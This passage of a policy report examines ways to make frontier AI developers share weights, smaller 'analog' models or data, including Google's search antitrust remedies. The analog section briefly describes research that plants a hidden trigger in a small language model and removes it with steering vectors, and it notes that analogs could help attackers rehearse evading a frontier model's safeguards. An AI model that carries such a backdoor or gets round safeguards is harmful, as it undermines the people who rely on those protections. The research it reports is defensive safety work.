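An AI law would therefore be safest if it applied only to models trained after its enactment. Developers would then know the term before investing, as Monsanto did after 1978. A law that covered existing weights would be more vulnerable, though no statute has promised AI developers secrecy as explicitly as the 1972 pesticide law did. A more serious difference is that Monsanto gave up its exclusivity in exchange for permission to sell. An American developer needs no federal licence to release a model, and one that uses a model only for its own research isn't seeking to sell it.

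Musser suggests that the government make disclosure a condition of a benefit, such as a licence to operate a model, and never promise secrecy. Some legal scholars think this would defeat any claim for compensation. Others reply that the government cannot make a company give up its constitutional rights to get a licence. Musser also recommends arbitration on the FIFRA model, because a court is less likely to strike down a law that includes a way to pay the owner. In *Philip Morris v. Reilly*, a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that made tobacco companies disclose their formulas without compensation, although the judges disagreed on the reasons.

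The first AI case of this kind has not settled the question. California's AB 2013 requires developers to publish high-level information about their training data. Elon Musk's company xAI sued in December 2025, claiming that the law took its trade secrets. In March 2026 a federal court refused to suspend the law because xAI had not shown that such general disclosures threatened any secrets, and xAI appealed. A state that required developers to share weights could not rely on that defence, since a developer could easily show that its weights are valuable and secret.

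### Voluntary delays

In 2019, OpenAI released GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion weights, in stages. In February it published a research paper and a much smaller version, but held back the full model because it feared people would use it to produce deceptive text. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. By then, two computer scientists from Brown University had built and released a similar model for about $50,000 worth of computing. The delay gave researchers time to study the risks, but OpenAI could not keep the technology exclusive once the method was public and cheap to repeat.

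Some software companies commit in their licences to making their code open source by a set date. Under the Business Source License, which the database company MariaDB developed, anyone can read the code immediately, but the company can restrict commercial use of each version until it becomes open source, no more than four years after publication. Sentry, which makes tools for finding software errors, introduced a similar licence in 2023 with a two-year term. The company does not have to act again when the term ends, because users already have the code and the licence changes automatically.

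Even so, four years was too long for some users. In August 2023 HashiCorp, which makes tools for managing cloud computing, moved its Terraform program from an open-source licence to the Business Source License. Other companies and developers took the last open version and continued it as a separate project, OpenTofu. If an AI model had always been closed, rivals would have no open version to start from.

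xAI has relied on promises. It opened the weights of Grok-1 in March 2024, according to People Matters. In August 2025 it released the weights of Grok 2.5, which Musk described as its best model of the previous year. As Jiang, in *Elon Musk's xAI joins open-source AI race against China*, reported, he also said that Grok 3 would follow within six months. The Grok 2.5 release had strings attached: Outlook Business' *Elon Musk's xAI Open-Sources Grok 2.5* describes a custom licence that limited commercial products based on the model. The European Open Source AI Index's *Grok 2* entry lists no training code and no information about the training data.

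Shortly before the six months ended, Musk answered "Yes" when asked whether xAI would open Grok 3, according to TechBriefly's *Elon Musk confirms xAI will open source Grok 3 model* (2026). A year after the original promise, xAI had still not released it, according to 0dev's *Community questions Elon Musk's missed timeline for open-sourcing Grok 3*, a summary of a Reddit discussion. Nobody could force xAI to keep its promise. If xAI had given the weights to a custodian with instructions to release them on the deadline, the release would not have depended on Musk's later preferences.

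Other developers decide which models to open by comparing them with their own best models. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* notes that OpenAI approved its open-weight GPT-OSS models in August 2025 partly because they were weaker than its closed ones, including GPT-5, which it released two days later. An expiring term would make this practice mandatory, but the legislature would decide how far behind an open model could be.

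Researchers also delay publishing methods. Security researchers who find a software flaw often give the people responsible time to fix it before revealing the details. *Thoughts on open source AI* gives the example of Google's attack on SHA-1, a formula for checking whether someone has altered a file. Google published proof that the attack worked, but waited 90 days before releasing the code so that users could switch to something safer. In 2025, Google DeepMind reportedly began delaying by six months the generative AI papers it considered strategically important.

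A delay can have large effects even when it covers only one result. Mark and Scher describe how physicists, reportedly led by Leo Szilard, withheld research on nuclear fission from 1940 so that Nazi Germany could not use it. One unpublished paper showed that graphite would work well in a nuclear reactor. German scientists got the same measurement wrong and relied on scarce heavy water instead. A term for AI methods would need some provision for discoveries like this, which might be just as dangerous when the term expired.

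The US government already enforces deadlines for making research it pays for free to read. From 2008, scientists funded by the National Institutes of Health had to make their papers free within 12 months of publication, and since July 2025 they have had to do so immediately. The agency can require this because it funds the work, and it has no such influence over a company that pays for its own research.

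### How long an AI term could last

No single fixed term can suit every rate of progress. Suppose that capability doubles every d months and that the leader always has a model at the frontier. Suppose also that the leader must release each model T months after finishing it, and that rivals can use the model as soon as it is released. The leader's newest model will then be 2^(T/d) times as capable as the one it has just released. To keep that ratio at 4 or less, T can be at most 2d.

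A developer that spends $1 billion on a model and earns $100 million a month from it after running costs would need an exclusivity term of at least 10 months to recover its costs. This assumes that sales start the day training ends and stop when rivals receive the model, that every training run succeeds, and that the developer pays no interest.

| Capability doubles every | Longest term that keeps the gap at 4 | Earnings in that time | Surplus or shortfall |
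|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 24 months | $2.4 billion | $1.4 billion surplus |
| 6 months | 12 months | $1.2 billion | $200 million surplus |
| 5 months | 10 months | $1.0 billion | None |
| 3 months | 6 months | $600 million | $400 million shortfall |
| 1 month | 2 months | $200 million | $800 million shortfall |

When capability doubles every six months, any term between 10 and 12 months meets both conditions, but no term does if capability doubles in less than five months. If a legislature chose an 11-month term when progress was slow and capability later began to double every month, the same term would allow a more than 2,000-fold gap.

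The margin at six months is also fragile. Suppose the developer uses a model for its own research for three months before selling it. If the exclusive term starts with the first sale, ten months of sales bring the release to month 13, when the leader is already about 4.5 times ahead. If the term starts with internal use, the developer has only nine months to sell the model within the 12-month limit and ends up $100 million short. And if only half of all training runs produced a useful model, the developer would need 20 months of sales from each success to cover the failures.

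Other assumptions make the calculation too pessimistic. An innovator can often profit without a legal monopoly because it was first, which partly answers the usual concern, raised in ICLE's *A Framework for Understanding and Evaluating AI Commercialization Strategies*, that companies invest less if they cannot control what they create. Scherer (2014), in *First Mover Advantages and Optimal Patent Protection*, observes that Nordhaus's theory almost ignored this advantage. An AI developer might keep many customers after sharing a model because they already rely on its service. If it kept half its monthly earnings and the model remained useful for 14 months, six months of exclusivity would be enough, because the developer would earn $600 million before the release and $400 million afterwards.

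The $800 million shortfall in the fastest case is also partly misleading. If capability doubled every month, the leader's newest model would be 16 times as capable as a four-month-old one, and customers would probably have stopped paying $100 million a month for the old model whether or not rivals had it. In Nordhaus's terms, the model's useful life L would be shorter than the term t, so a longer term would not increase the developer's earnings. The developer would invest $1 billion only if it expected much higher monthly earnings or could use the model to build something more valuable. At $500 million a month, it could recover its costs in two months.

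An exclusivity term that looks reasonable for protecting investment might do nothing for competition at first. *Open Questions On Open Weights* puts the best closed models about six months ahead of the best open-weight one. If that gap persists, a law that released weights after ten months would give rivals a model weaker than one they could already download. The law would start to help rivals only if the leader pulled further ahead, or if the law also covered methods that rivals had not discovered themselves. A legislature might still want the law as a precaution, since passing one after the lead had begun to grow could take too long.

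### Making the term more flexible

A law could set the term at two doublings of capability instead of a number of months. The permitted gap would stay at a factor of 4 however fast progress was. But a regulator would need a reliable measure of capability, and different measures can give conflicting results, as they did for GPT-4o and o3. The regulator would also depend on data from the developer, which could get a longer term by making its progress look slow. Tests by independent evaluators would help only if they covered models that the developer used internally.

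Release could instead depend on a visible event, such as the developer starting to use the second successor to a model. This is close to xAI's stated practice of opening older models after newer ones replace them. A developer could delay the deadline by calling a new model an update, so the law would need to define a successor. Any trigger would have to work automatically, because an agency could easily take more than two months to decide whether a two-month term had ended. Mark and Scher warn that American agencies' rulemaking procedures may be too slow for AI.

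Licence fees could make up the shortfall. In the fastest case, eight rivals paying $100 million each would cover the $800 million. A modest fee did not stop companies from using Bell's transistor patents, and FIFRA lets competitors go ahead before the price is settled. But there are few frontier developers, so each might have to pay a large fee.

The constitutional standard for compensation could raise the price further. The U.S. Supreme Court treated the value of Monsanto's secrets as the competitive advantage of keeping them exclusive. If a court applied this to a developer whose model sped up its own research, compensation might have to cover the value of the future lead as well as the cost of training. Rivals could not afford that, and an arbitrator could only guess at the amount. A law that gave developers clear notice and made the duty to share a condition of a licence might avoid the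 problem, because enforcing the duty would then not be a taking that requires compensation.

The government could also offer a prize to any developer that shares a model of a given quality. In 1839 the French government granted pensions to Louis Daguerre and to the son of his late partner, Nicéphore Niépce, and published their photographic process for the world to use. A prize lets rivals use the technology free while the inventor still gets a return. But it could be expensive. If the leading developer needed $800 million for each model and built a new one every two months, the government would pay that company alone $4.8 billion a year. A purely voluntary scheme would also fail in the most important case, because a developer that expected its lead to become worth much more than the prize would decline it.

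None of these payments addresses proliferation. How well rivals can compete depends on how far the shared model lags behind the leader's newest one, but the danger depends on what the shared model can do and how well people can defend against it. If capability doubled every month, a two-month-old model would be a quarter as capable as the leader's newest but could still be more dangerous than anything released before it. Nobody can recall published weights, so a legislature might allow release only after a safety test. Mark and Scher favour requiring government approval before a developer releases a dangerous model, much as regulators approve new drugs and aircraft.

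A safety test could also weaken the deadline, because a developer whose model failed would keep its exclusivity. Developers would then have a reason to neglect safeguards or exaggerate the risks, and the most powerful models would be the most likely to stay exclusive. The law could remove that incentive by requiring the developer of a failed model to license the weights to a few approved rivals, or let them use the model on its own servers, instead of publishing it. Before the term ran out, a regulator would have to decide which rivals qualified, and those rivals would need security strong enough to keep the weights from being stolen.

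## A proposal to require small open versions of frontier models

A law could avoid some of the risks of releasing frontier weights by requiring developers to share a much smaller model instead. Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues proposed this in *Position* (October 2025). Any laboratory that released a frontier model would also have to publish an "analog", a small open-weight model trained like the large one and distilled from it. Outside researchers could look for safety problems and remedies in the analog, and the developer could apply their findings to the frontier model.

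All four authors work at the AI company Martian. One of them, Narmeen Oozeer, led one of the two experiments they mainly rely on, which tested whether safety methods carry over from one model to another. A company that does this kind of research would benefit from a steady supply of new models to study.

### What developers would have to publish

Upadhyay and colleagues would use existing definitions of a frontier model, such as the one in the EU AI Act. These usually depend on how much computing went into training, how large the model is or how widely the developer deploys it. The analog would have 0.5 to 5 per cent as many parameters, or weights, as the frontier model. It would use the same training data and objectives and a similar architecture (the way the model's parts fit together).

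The developer would have to publish the analog one to three months after deploying the frontier model. It would release the weights under a permissive licence, with a general description of the training data and either the training scripts or equivalent documentation. Before publishing, it would check that the analog did not help people extract the frontier model's capabilities or bypass its safeguards. The scheme would be voluntary in the first year, perhaps with incentives, and compulsory from the second. Regulators could then fine developers that did not comply or suspend their future releases.

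The duty begins only when a developer releases a frontier model, so a developer could avoid it by keeping its best model for its own research.

Upadhyay and colleagues estimate that an analog with 8 billion parameters would cost $92,759, about 0.1 per cent of the cost of training a frontier model. This looks too low for the model they describe. When two models train on the same data, training cost rises roughly in line with size, so an analog would cost about 0.5 to 5 per cent as much as the original, or $5 million to $50 million for a $1 billion training run. They reply that the analog can reuse the frontier model's data and infrastructure, but three-quarters of their own estimate is for training compute. Even the higher figure would be unlikely to stop a developer from building a frontier model.

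### Whether findings carry over to larger models

The proposal depends on small models being a good guide to large ones. Much of the evidence concerns steering vectors, which are directions in a model's internal calculations. Adding one while the model runs pushes it towards or away from some behaviour. Oozeer's team planted a hidden trigger for bad behaviour in a model with 0.5 billion parameters and found a vector that almost stopped the trigger from working. They then translated the vector for models with 1.5 billion and 3 billion parameters, where the trigger's success rate fell from about 100 per cent to below 5 per cent. In the other main experiment, Andrew Lee and colleagues moved vectors from models with 1 billion or 3 billion parameters to one with 8 billion, and the vectors worked about as well as the larger model's own.

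The larger model in these tests was at most eight times the size of the smaller one, whereas a frontier model would be 20 to 200 times the size of its analog. *VERS* (2026) reports a test closer to that range. The researchers took a steering direction from a model with 1.7 billion parameters and applied it to larger models from the same family, with up to 235 billion. At every size, the direction made the models reason more briefly and express fewer doubts. The researchers had less success with a tool that describes a model's internal states in words. When they rebuilt the states of two larger models from these descriptions, they recovered 33 to 39 per cent of the variation, compared with 63 per cent for the small model. The descriptions also contained little that was specific to the larger model.

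This is a serious limitation for oversight, because the most worrying behaviours may be ones that only the large model has. Upadhyay and colleagues acknowledge that some behaviours may not appear in an analog and that research on transfer is at an early stage. Translating a vector also requires access to the larger model's internal states, which outside researchers would not have, so the developer would have to do it. The proposal does not require this. Analogs therefore seem more useful for inventing safety methods than for checking whether a particular frontier model is safe.

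If remedies carry over from an analog to the frontier model, attacks may too, so someone could use the analog to practise getting round the frontier model's safeguards. Limiting a model's size also does not reliably limit its dangerous knowledge. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b was weaker overall than the company's best closed model, but *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) notes that it scored only 1.2 percentage points lower on practical knowledge relevant to biological risks. As frontier models improve, a model one-twentieth of their size could also become more dangerous than today's largest models.

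### How far analogs would narrow a lead

Upadhyay and colleagues designed the proposal to preserve the developer's commercial advantage. The developer would not have to disclose its training infrastructure, its detailed data or the proprietary methods it uses to adjust weights during training. The wide size range would also hide how large the frontier model is, since an analog with 8 billion parameters could correspond to a frontier model with anywhere from 160 billion to 1.6 trillion.

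Protecting these secrets can make the analog less useful. The more closely the analog resembles the frontier model, the more rivals can learn from its architecture and training scripts. If the developer replaces a script with documentation that omits an important technique, rivals learn less, but outside researchers may study a model that differs from the frontier model in ways they cannot see.

The authors compare their proposal with the American rules on generic drugs, which combine a period of exclusivity with later competition. But a generic drug replaces the original, whereas the authors design the analog so that customers cannot substitute it for the frontier model. Releasing the full weights after a delay would be closer to the drug rules.

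They also point to Meta's Llama models, which have supported more than 60 peer-reviewed safety studies, and say that Meta reported no measurable loss of revenue from its paid service. The studies are good evidence that researchers want open models. Meta's revenue report is weaker evidence about lost sales, because Meta makes most of its money from advertising. A company that depends on selling access to its models would be risking more of its revenue.

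An analog would reach rivals within three months, far sooner than Bell's patents did, and would probably do little to discourage investment. But other frontier developers already have models much better than the analog. They would gain mainly from any new methods revealed in the scripts, so the proposal would do little to restore contestability.

### Full openness and the openness trap

A law could go further and require full openness, but a developer might respond by raising its prices. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025; revised November 2026) studies such a mandate with a mathematical model. Openness here includes anything that makes an AI model easier to adapt, from documentation to downloadable weights. In the mathematical model, an incumbent developer sells access to its AI model, and a second company, the deployer, adapts it into a product such as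 a coding assistant. In the second of two periods, an entrant offers an equally capable rival to the incumbent's AI model.

In the first period, the incumbent decides how open to be and whether to charge a high or a low fee. Greater openness and a lower fee both encourage the deployer to put more work into its product, which attracts more use. In the second period, the deployer chooses between the two models. Its experience with the incumbent's model makes that model cheaper to adapt again. But whatever the incumbent has published also makes the entrant's model cheaper to adapt. With both developers charging the low fee in the second period, the deployer stays with the incumbent if

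k × Q ≥ η

where Q is the deployer's work in the first period, k is how much it learns from each unit of that work, and η is the incumbent's openness in the first period.

The incumbent's best strategy depends on k.

| Strategy | Learning | First-period fee | First-period openness | Deployer's later choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harvest | Weak | High | Full | Switches to the entrant |
| Defend | Stronger | High | Low enough to keep the deployer | Stays |
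| Dominate | Strongest | Low | Higher than under Defend, but not full | Stays |

Under Harvest, keeping the deployer would cost too much, so the incumbent earns what it can before the deployer leaves. Under Defend, future sales are worth protecting, so the incumbent publishes less to make switching harder. Under Dominate, the incumbent gives up some revenue at first by charging a low fee, because this leads to more use and more learning. The deployer then has a stronger reason to stay, even though the incumbent publishes more.

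Suppose a law requires full openness. Xu and colleagues consider only values of k at which the incumbent would then lose the deployer whatever fee it charged. An incumbent that would have chosen Dominate no longer has a reason to offer the low fee, so it switches to Harvest and charges the high one. The deployer may then do less work in the first period, even though the model is easier to adapt. It does more in the second period, because the incumbent's disclosures have made the entrant's model easier to adapt. If the loss in the first period exceeds the gain in the second, the mandate has created what Xu and colleagues call an openness trap.

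They measure welfare as the three companies' profits plus the benefit to users. The mandate changes nothing under Harvest and always raises welfare under Defend. It lowers welfare only when the incumbent would otherwise choose Dominate and k is above the level at which Dominate and Harvest produce equal welfare.

The next table applies their formulas to the numbers in their main example. With the mandate, openness is always 1.5, the first-period fee is 2.5 and welfare is 154.

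| k | Strategy without the mandate | Openness | First-period fee | Welfare | Effect of the mandate on welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | Harvest | 1.50 | 2.5 | 154 | None |
| 0.21 | Defend | 0.36 | 2.5 | 58 | Up 96 |
| 0.25 | Dominate | 1.29 | 0.5 | 145 | Up 9 |
| 0.26 | Dominate | 1.41 | 0.5 | 159 | Down 5 |

In the last row, the incumbent was already almost fully open, so the mandate makes adaptation only slightly easier. The fee, however, rises fivefold. The deployer's first-period work falls from 5.4 to 3.1. Welfare drops by 13 in the first period and rises by about 8 in the second. In this example, the trap exists only when k is between about 0.257 and 0.267, the upper limit of the analysis. The largest possible loss is about 15, far less than the gain in the Defend row.

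The trap also depends heavily on the assumption that the deployer's experience is useless with any other model. In the same example, the trap disappears if experience with the incumbent's model also makes the entrant's model cheaper to adapt, even with a learning coefficient of only 0.005. It also disappears if openness helps the deployer adapt the entrant's model at most two-thirds as much as the incumbent's. Letting the incumbent choose any fee, instead of one of two, might also change the result. Low entry costs can make the trap more likely, but at intermediate entry costs in this example, a mandate raises welfare by letting in a rival that the incumbent would otherwise have kept out.

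Xu and colleagues assume that the deployer keeps paying the incumbent for access. For a mandate on weights, their most important omission is self-hosting. A deployer that could download the weights could run the model itself or pay a cheaper host, so the incumbent would find a fivefold fee increase hard to sustain. The trap is therefore more plausible under a law that makes developers publish tools and documentation but lets them keep control of access to the model. An analog mandate would probably not cause the trap, because a small model would do less to help customers switch.

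### When developers would rather pay a penalty

Xu and colleagues assume that the incumbent obeys the law. Qiu, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation*, let the developer decide whether to comply. They had in mind laws such as the EU AI Act, which exempts open-source models from some documentation duties and so makes staying closed more expensive. In their model, a regulator sets a minimum level of openness and a penalty for falling below it. The developer then chooses how open to be, and a specialist company improves the developer's AI model for a particular use. Openness makes those improvements cheaper but reduces what the developer can charge for access.

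A developer that would otherwise stay closed complies only if

P ≥ R × [A + (s − g − h) × B]

where P is the penalty and R is the required openness. A and B are the model's performance before and after the specialist improves it. A developer that opens its model pays for documentation and safe release, which cost more for a stronger model, and gives up its share s of the revenue. In return, it gains reputation, g, and saves hosting costs, h.

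If the penalty is too low for the openness required, the developer keeps the model closed and pays the penalty, which makes both companies worse off. If the penalty and the required openness are both too high, the developer withdraws the model. Between these extremes, a mandate can benefit both companies when the original model is weak, because the specialist improves it so much. When the model is strong, the mandate can still help the specialist, but it makes the developer worse off.

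The formula suggests that a fixed fine would become less effective as models improved. If A and B grew fivefold and nothing else changed, the penalty would have to grow fivefold too. Qiu and colleagues suggest adjusting penalties to a model's performance. Otherwise, the leader could treat the fine as a minor business expense while weaker developers complied.

Their result on withdrawal depends on the assumption that a model earns nothing unless the developer releases it. A developer that could use an unreleased model for AI-automated research would have more reason to withdraw it, so a harsh mandate could leave the public and rivals with less access than before.

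### Misuse and automated research

Both of these models assume that a frontier model already exists, so they don't estimate how a mandate would affect investment in the next one or whether the mandate would narrow a lead in capability. They also leave out misuse.

*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) accounts for misuse by comparing how soon different groups could get a similar capability if the developer withheld the weights. In the baseline example, sophisticated attackers need about 1.05 years on average, and defenders with fewer resources need about 1.43. After one year, these attackers would have a 61 per cent chance of having a substitute, compared with 50 per cent for the defenders, so immediate release would add more to the defenders' capability. But opportunistic attackers might have no other way to get the model, and release would give them almost its full capability.

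Commey compares hosted access, early access for defenders followed by public release, open weights with safeguards, and open weights with few restrictions. Each is best under some assumptions about misuse, the value of wider access and how much it matters that released weights cannot be recalled. Adding misuse to Xu and colleagues' analysis could therefore reverse some of its results, including the large gain from openness under Defend. Commey's analysis starts with a finished model, so it does not cover the effect on research either.

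*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models AI-automated research, with three laboratories competing to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Over that period, the improving AI makes research ten times as fast for the same compute. Each laboratory gains from arriving first but bears only part of the added risk that everyone will lose control of AI. In an illustrative scenario, the competing laboratories get there in 18 months, compared with 69 months at the pace that serves their joint interests.

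If every laboratory published its findings immediately, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the 69-month pace. Weaker incentives to invest, usually an objection to forced sharing, are an advantage in this model because slower progress leaves more time for safety research. But the result requires complete and immediate publication. Gan notes that real releases come late, that laboratories keep some research private and that foreign rivals can use what they publish. The model also covers only the danger of losing control, not the harm that people could do with the published findings. Analogs would arrive up to three months late and leave the developer's most valuable methods secret, so laboratories would still have most of their reason to race.

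## Orders to Google and Meta to share with AI rivals

The analog mandate is only a proposal, but courts and regulators have already ordered Google and Meta to share other resources with AI developers. In the United States, a federal court ordered Google to hand over some of its search data. In Europe, the European Commission, which enforces EU competition law, ordered Meta to give rival AI assistants free access to WhatsApp and set out how Google must open its Android phone software to them. These orders cover data and access to users, but none requires a developer to share the weights of a frontier model.

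### How a search case came to cover AI

The US government and a group of states sued Google on 20 October 2020 under the Sherman Act, which the government had also used against Bell. In August 2024, Judge Amit Mehta found that Google had illegally maintained monopolies in general web search and in the text advertisements shown with search results. Google had paid phone makers, mobile carriers and browser developers to make its search engine the default. The payments exceeded $26 billion in 2021, and about half of American searches went through the channels the contracts covered.

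In *United States v. Google LLC*, Mehta (2025) explained in his September remedies opinion why banning exclusive contracts would not be enough. Every search and click helps a search engine learn which pages are useful, so more users lead to better results, which attract more users. Google received nine times as many queries as all its rivals combined, and 19 times as many on mobile devices. In one week's sample of 3.7 million different search phrases, 93 per cent appeared only on Google and 4.8 per cent only on Microsoft's Bing. A lead in AI-automated research might reinforce itself in a similar way, though Google's did so through user data.

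At the first trial, in autumn 2023, no witness described generative AI as a near-term threat to search engines, but the first witness at the hearing on remedies put it at the centre of the case. Mehta decided to include AI companies in the remedies because chatbots now answer many of the questions people used to type into a search engine, and because Google could use the same kind of contracts to extend its dominance to AI. Google therefore cannot make a phone maker install its Gemini assistant as a condition of getting Google Maps or the Android app store. It can still pay for default placement, but those contracts must end after a year.

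Mehta did not regard Google as the leader in AI. OpenAI put its own share of the US market at about 85 per cent in December 2024, and Gemini's at 7 per cent. OpenAI can apply for Google's data like any other rival, so the order could weaken Google's hold on search while strengthening the company with the most popular chatbot. That makes it a poor model for narrowing a lead among frontier developers.

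### What Google must share

The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Final Judgment* (2025), which Mehta signed on 5 December, orders Google to provide four things to approved competitors.

| What Google provides | Contents | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Index data | Each page's address and identifier, its duplicates, when Google first saw and last visited it, a spam score and a device-type label | One snapshot; no page contents |
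| User data | Searches and how people responded to the results, from the datasets behind two systems, Glue and RankEmbed | At least two releases, after privacy protection |
| Live search results | Google's ranked web results, with some maps, images and other features | Five-year licence; at most 40 per cent of a competitor's US queries in the first year, then a falling share |
| Text advertisements | Advertisements to show with search results | Five-year licence; no underlying advertising data |

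A search index is a database of web pages that a search engine can return. From a snapshot of Google's index data, a competitor learns which pages Google considers worth keeping, but it still has to visit them, extract their contents and build its own index. Witnesses described an "80-20 problem", in which a new search engine can learn to answer 80 per cent of queries fairly quickly, but the rest require obscure sources that are hard to find. The snapshot should help most with those remaining queries.

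It could also improve chatbots. Many now look up web pages before answering, a technique known as grounding, which gives them information more recent than their training data and reduces errors. A better index would make these answers more accurate without changing the model.

Glue is a vast log of searches, results and what people did next, such as clicking on or hovering over a link. RankEmbed is an AI model that finds relevant pages even when they do not contain the words of the query. Google trained it partly on searches and clicks from 70 days of logs. Google must share the user data behind RankEmbed but can keep the model and the scores that human raters gave to search results.

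The judgment also excludes algorithms, ranking signals and "post-trained LLMs", the large language models that Google has adapted for particular uses. Mehta refused several other requests:

- He excluded the Knowledge Graph, a database of five billion people, places and things with 500 billion connections among them, because Google did not build it directly from user data.
- He excluded advertising data because the plaintiffs had not shown that sharing it would increase competition.
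- He excluded the user data that Google uses to train Gemini because he saw little evidence that they gave Gemini an advantage. Google had considered using search clicks to pretrain its basic Gemini models, but decided that the benefits did not justify the cost.

The rules on live results also prevent something close to distillation. In the *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) that accompanied the judgment, the District Court agreed with Google that competitors should not use these results to train language models. Competitors can use the separate user data to improve their algorithms, but only to serve people through a search engine, text advertisements or an AI product that answers general questions.

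These exclusions follow from American antitrust law, which requires a remedy to fit the violation. Google had illegally limited its rivals' access to users, so Mehta ordered it to share data from users. He refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser, partly because he could not attribute enough of its dominance to the illegal contracts, since Google had also hired good engineers and built the best search engine. The requirement severely limits what a court could do about a lead in AI, because a developer that pulled ahead through faster research alone would have broken no antitrust law.

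### Who can receive the data

Only a "Qualified Competitor" can use the remedies. It must offer, or plan to offer, a general search engine, search advertisements or a general question-answering AI product in the United States. It must also meet data security standards, accept regular audits, pose no risk to national security and show that it plans to invest and compete "in or with" the search markets. The words "or with" let a chatbot developer qualify without building a conventional search engine.

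Competitors must requalify every year. The plaintiffs called this unnecessary red tape and proposed audits when there was reason for suspicion. Mehta sided with Google because an audit would probably reveal misuse only after the harm was done. He expected Microsoft, DuckDuckGo and OpenAI to requalify easily.

The judgment gives much of the detailed work to a technical committee of five experts. The federal government, one group of states and Google each choose a member, and those three choose the other two. The committee can interview Google's staff, inspect its documents and study its source code. It investigates complaints and recommends security standards, but the plaintiffs enforce the judgment and decide which companies qualify. Google pays for the committee and can challenge its recommendations in court. Mehta allowed these challenges because both sides agreed to them, though he doubted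 their assurance that they would bring him only the most important disputes.

An AI regulator with the same power to inspect source code could check that a developer had left nothing out. But Google's right to challenge recommendations gives it many chances to delay.

The judgment took effect on 3 February 2026 and lasts six years, unless the court extends it or the parties agree to end it early. Mehta expected setting up the committee and the sharing procedures to take the first year. The licences for live results and advertisements can outlast the judgment, because each runs for five years from the day it is signed. Google wanted them to end with the judgment, but DuckDuckGo warned that this would let Google shorten the licences by prolonging negotiations.

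### Google's objections

Google's economic expert, Kevin Murphy, argued that repeated disclosures would reduce Google's incentive to improve search, because rivals would share the returns. The plaintiffs' expert, Dr Chipty, expected the opposite, reasoning that Google would have to keep improving to stay ahead as rivals improved, and that the rivals would still need something of their own to attract users. Mehta took the risk of free-riding seriously but thought that competition in AI would force Google to keep investing. His answer is reasonable for search in 2025 but would be much weaker for a frontier developer whose rivals had already fallen too far behind to threaten it.

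Concern about free-riding changed the order. The plaintiffs wanted Google to supply live results at marginal cost, the extra cost of serving one more query. Brave, a small company that sells other companies search results from its own index, objected that this would attract companies that merely relabel Google's results. It would also undercut Brave's sales. Mehta therefore required terms no worse than those Google gives its other customers, and kept marginal-cost pricing only for the index and user data. He halved the proposed licence from ten years to five and added the 40 per cent cap, so that competitors would have to build their own systems. An AI mandate could face the same problem. If rivals could always use the leader's model cheaply, smaller developers might lose the customers who fund their research.

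*Google Avoids Breakup but Faces New Data Sharing Requirements*, from the Washington think tank AEI, makes the more basic criticism that if rivals need Google's data to compete, Google's success must depend on more than default placement. Mehta accepted that it did, but held that the illegal contracts had contributed substantially to Google's advantage in data. The law did not require him to calculate how much they had contributed, and nobody knows how much of the gap in quality the shared data will close.

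Mehta largely gave Google what it wanted on trade secrets by limiting the order to relatively raw data. He noted that Google had once supplied comparable index data to Yahoo Japan under a commercial agreement. He also thought user data would not reveal the "blueprints" of Google's technology. Competitors will see what people searched for and clicked on, but will have to work out for themselves how to use this to rank results well.

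Privacy is harder to protect. People ask search engines about illnesses, debts and other matters they would not discuss with a friend, and Mehta accepted that even protected data would probably contain highly sensitive information. Google (2025) argued in a September brief that letting competitors resell the data would endanger users' privacy and security. The final judgment bans competitors from sharing or selling the data without permission from the committee or the court. The plaintiffs wanted competitors to have more room to work with partners on new products, so Mehta allowed requests for exceptions.

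A ban on resale does not prevent a competitor from identifying someone in the data or losing the data to thieves. AEI asks how anyone can anonymise such large datasets and keep them useful. Removing rare queries would protect privacy well, because they are more likely to identify the person who made them, but Google's rivals most need help with those queries. The plaintiffs will choose the safeguards in consultation with the committee, and the court will consider how useful the protected data are when it decides how many times Google must share them.

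Google asked Mehta to suspend the sharing requirements until its appeal was decided. Its strongest argument is that it could not take the data back if it won. Mehta refused on 7 May 2026, according to MLex's *Google denied move to stay judgment in US DOJ search monopoly suit* (2026), because sharing was still months away and Google could not yet show that it faced irreparable harm. But he let Google ask again and ordered the Department of Justice to give 45 days' notice before any competitor gets access, so Google will have a chance to stop the first transfer shortly before it happens. A developer ordered to hand over model weights could argue more forcefully that sharing cannot be undone, because a leak would also make the weights available to people the court had never approved.

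### Why no sharing had begun by autumn 2026

The court was supposed to appoint all five members of the technical committee within 60 days of the judgment, by early February 2026. Sharma (2026) writes in *Search Remedies in Google Antitrust Case Can Work* that only three were in place in May. He mentions reports that Google had haggled over the members' pay and suggested making their jobs part-time.

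The parties then disagreed about how the committee should work. A May filing by the U.S. Department of Justice (2026) describes a dispute over whether Google's outside lawyers could see applicants' plans to compete with Google. The federal government and its allied states argued that the remedies would fail if companies could not safely give the committee confidential information. In summer, the parties were still negotiating the terms for the committee's staff, including whether anyone could compel them to testify (U.S. Department of Justice, *Joint Status Report*, 2026). The committee's lawyer did not send a proposal on protecting the staff from legal costs until 13 August, according to a later filing by the U.S. Department of Justice (2026).

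By October, Google was accusing the plaintiffs of demanding unreasonable remedies that went beyond the court's order, according to Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes*. Neither the court filings nor the press reports up to that point record any transfer of data to a competitor. More delay is likely even after the parties agree on privacy safeguards, because Google then has up to six months to implement them.

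Both sides have appealed. Google wants the appeals court to overturn the finding that it broke the law, which would remove the basis for the whole order. MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026) quotes Google's argument that "competition on the merits never violates the antitrust laws". The plaintiffs want stronger remedies. They object to letting Google keep sharing advertising revenue with Apple and others, according to MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026). Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default* reports that the states have asked for a ban on paying to be the default search engine. The Justice Department and Google have both asked the court to hear arguments as soon as 9 December 2026, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*.

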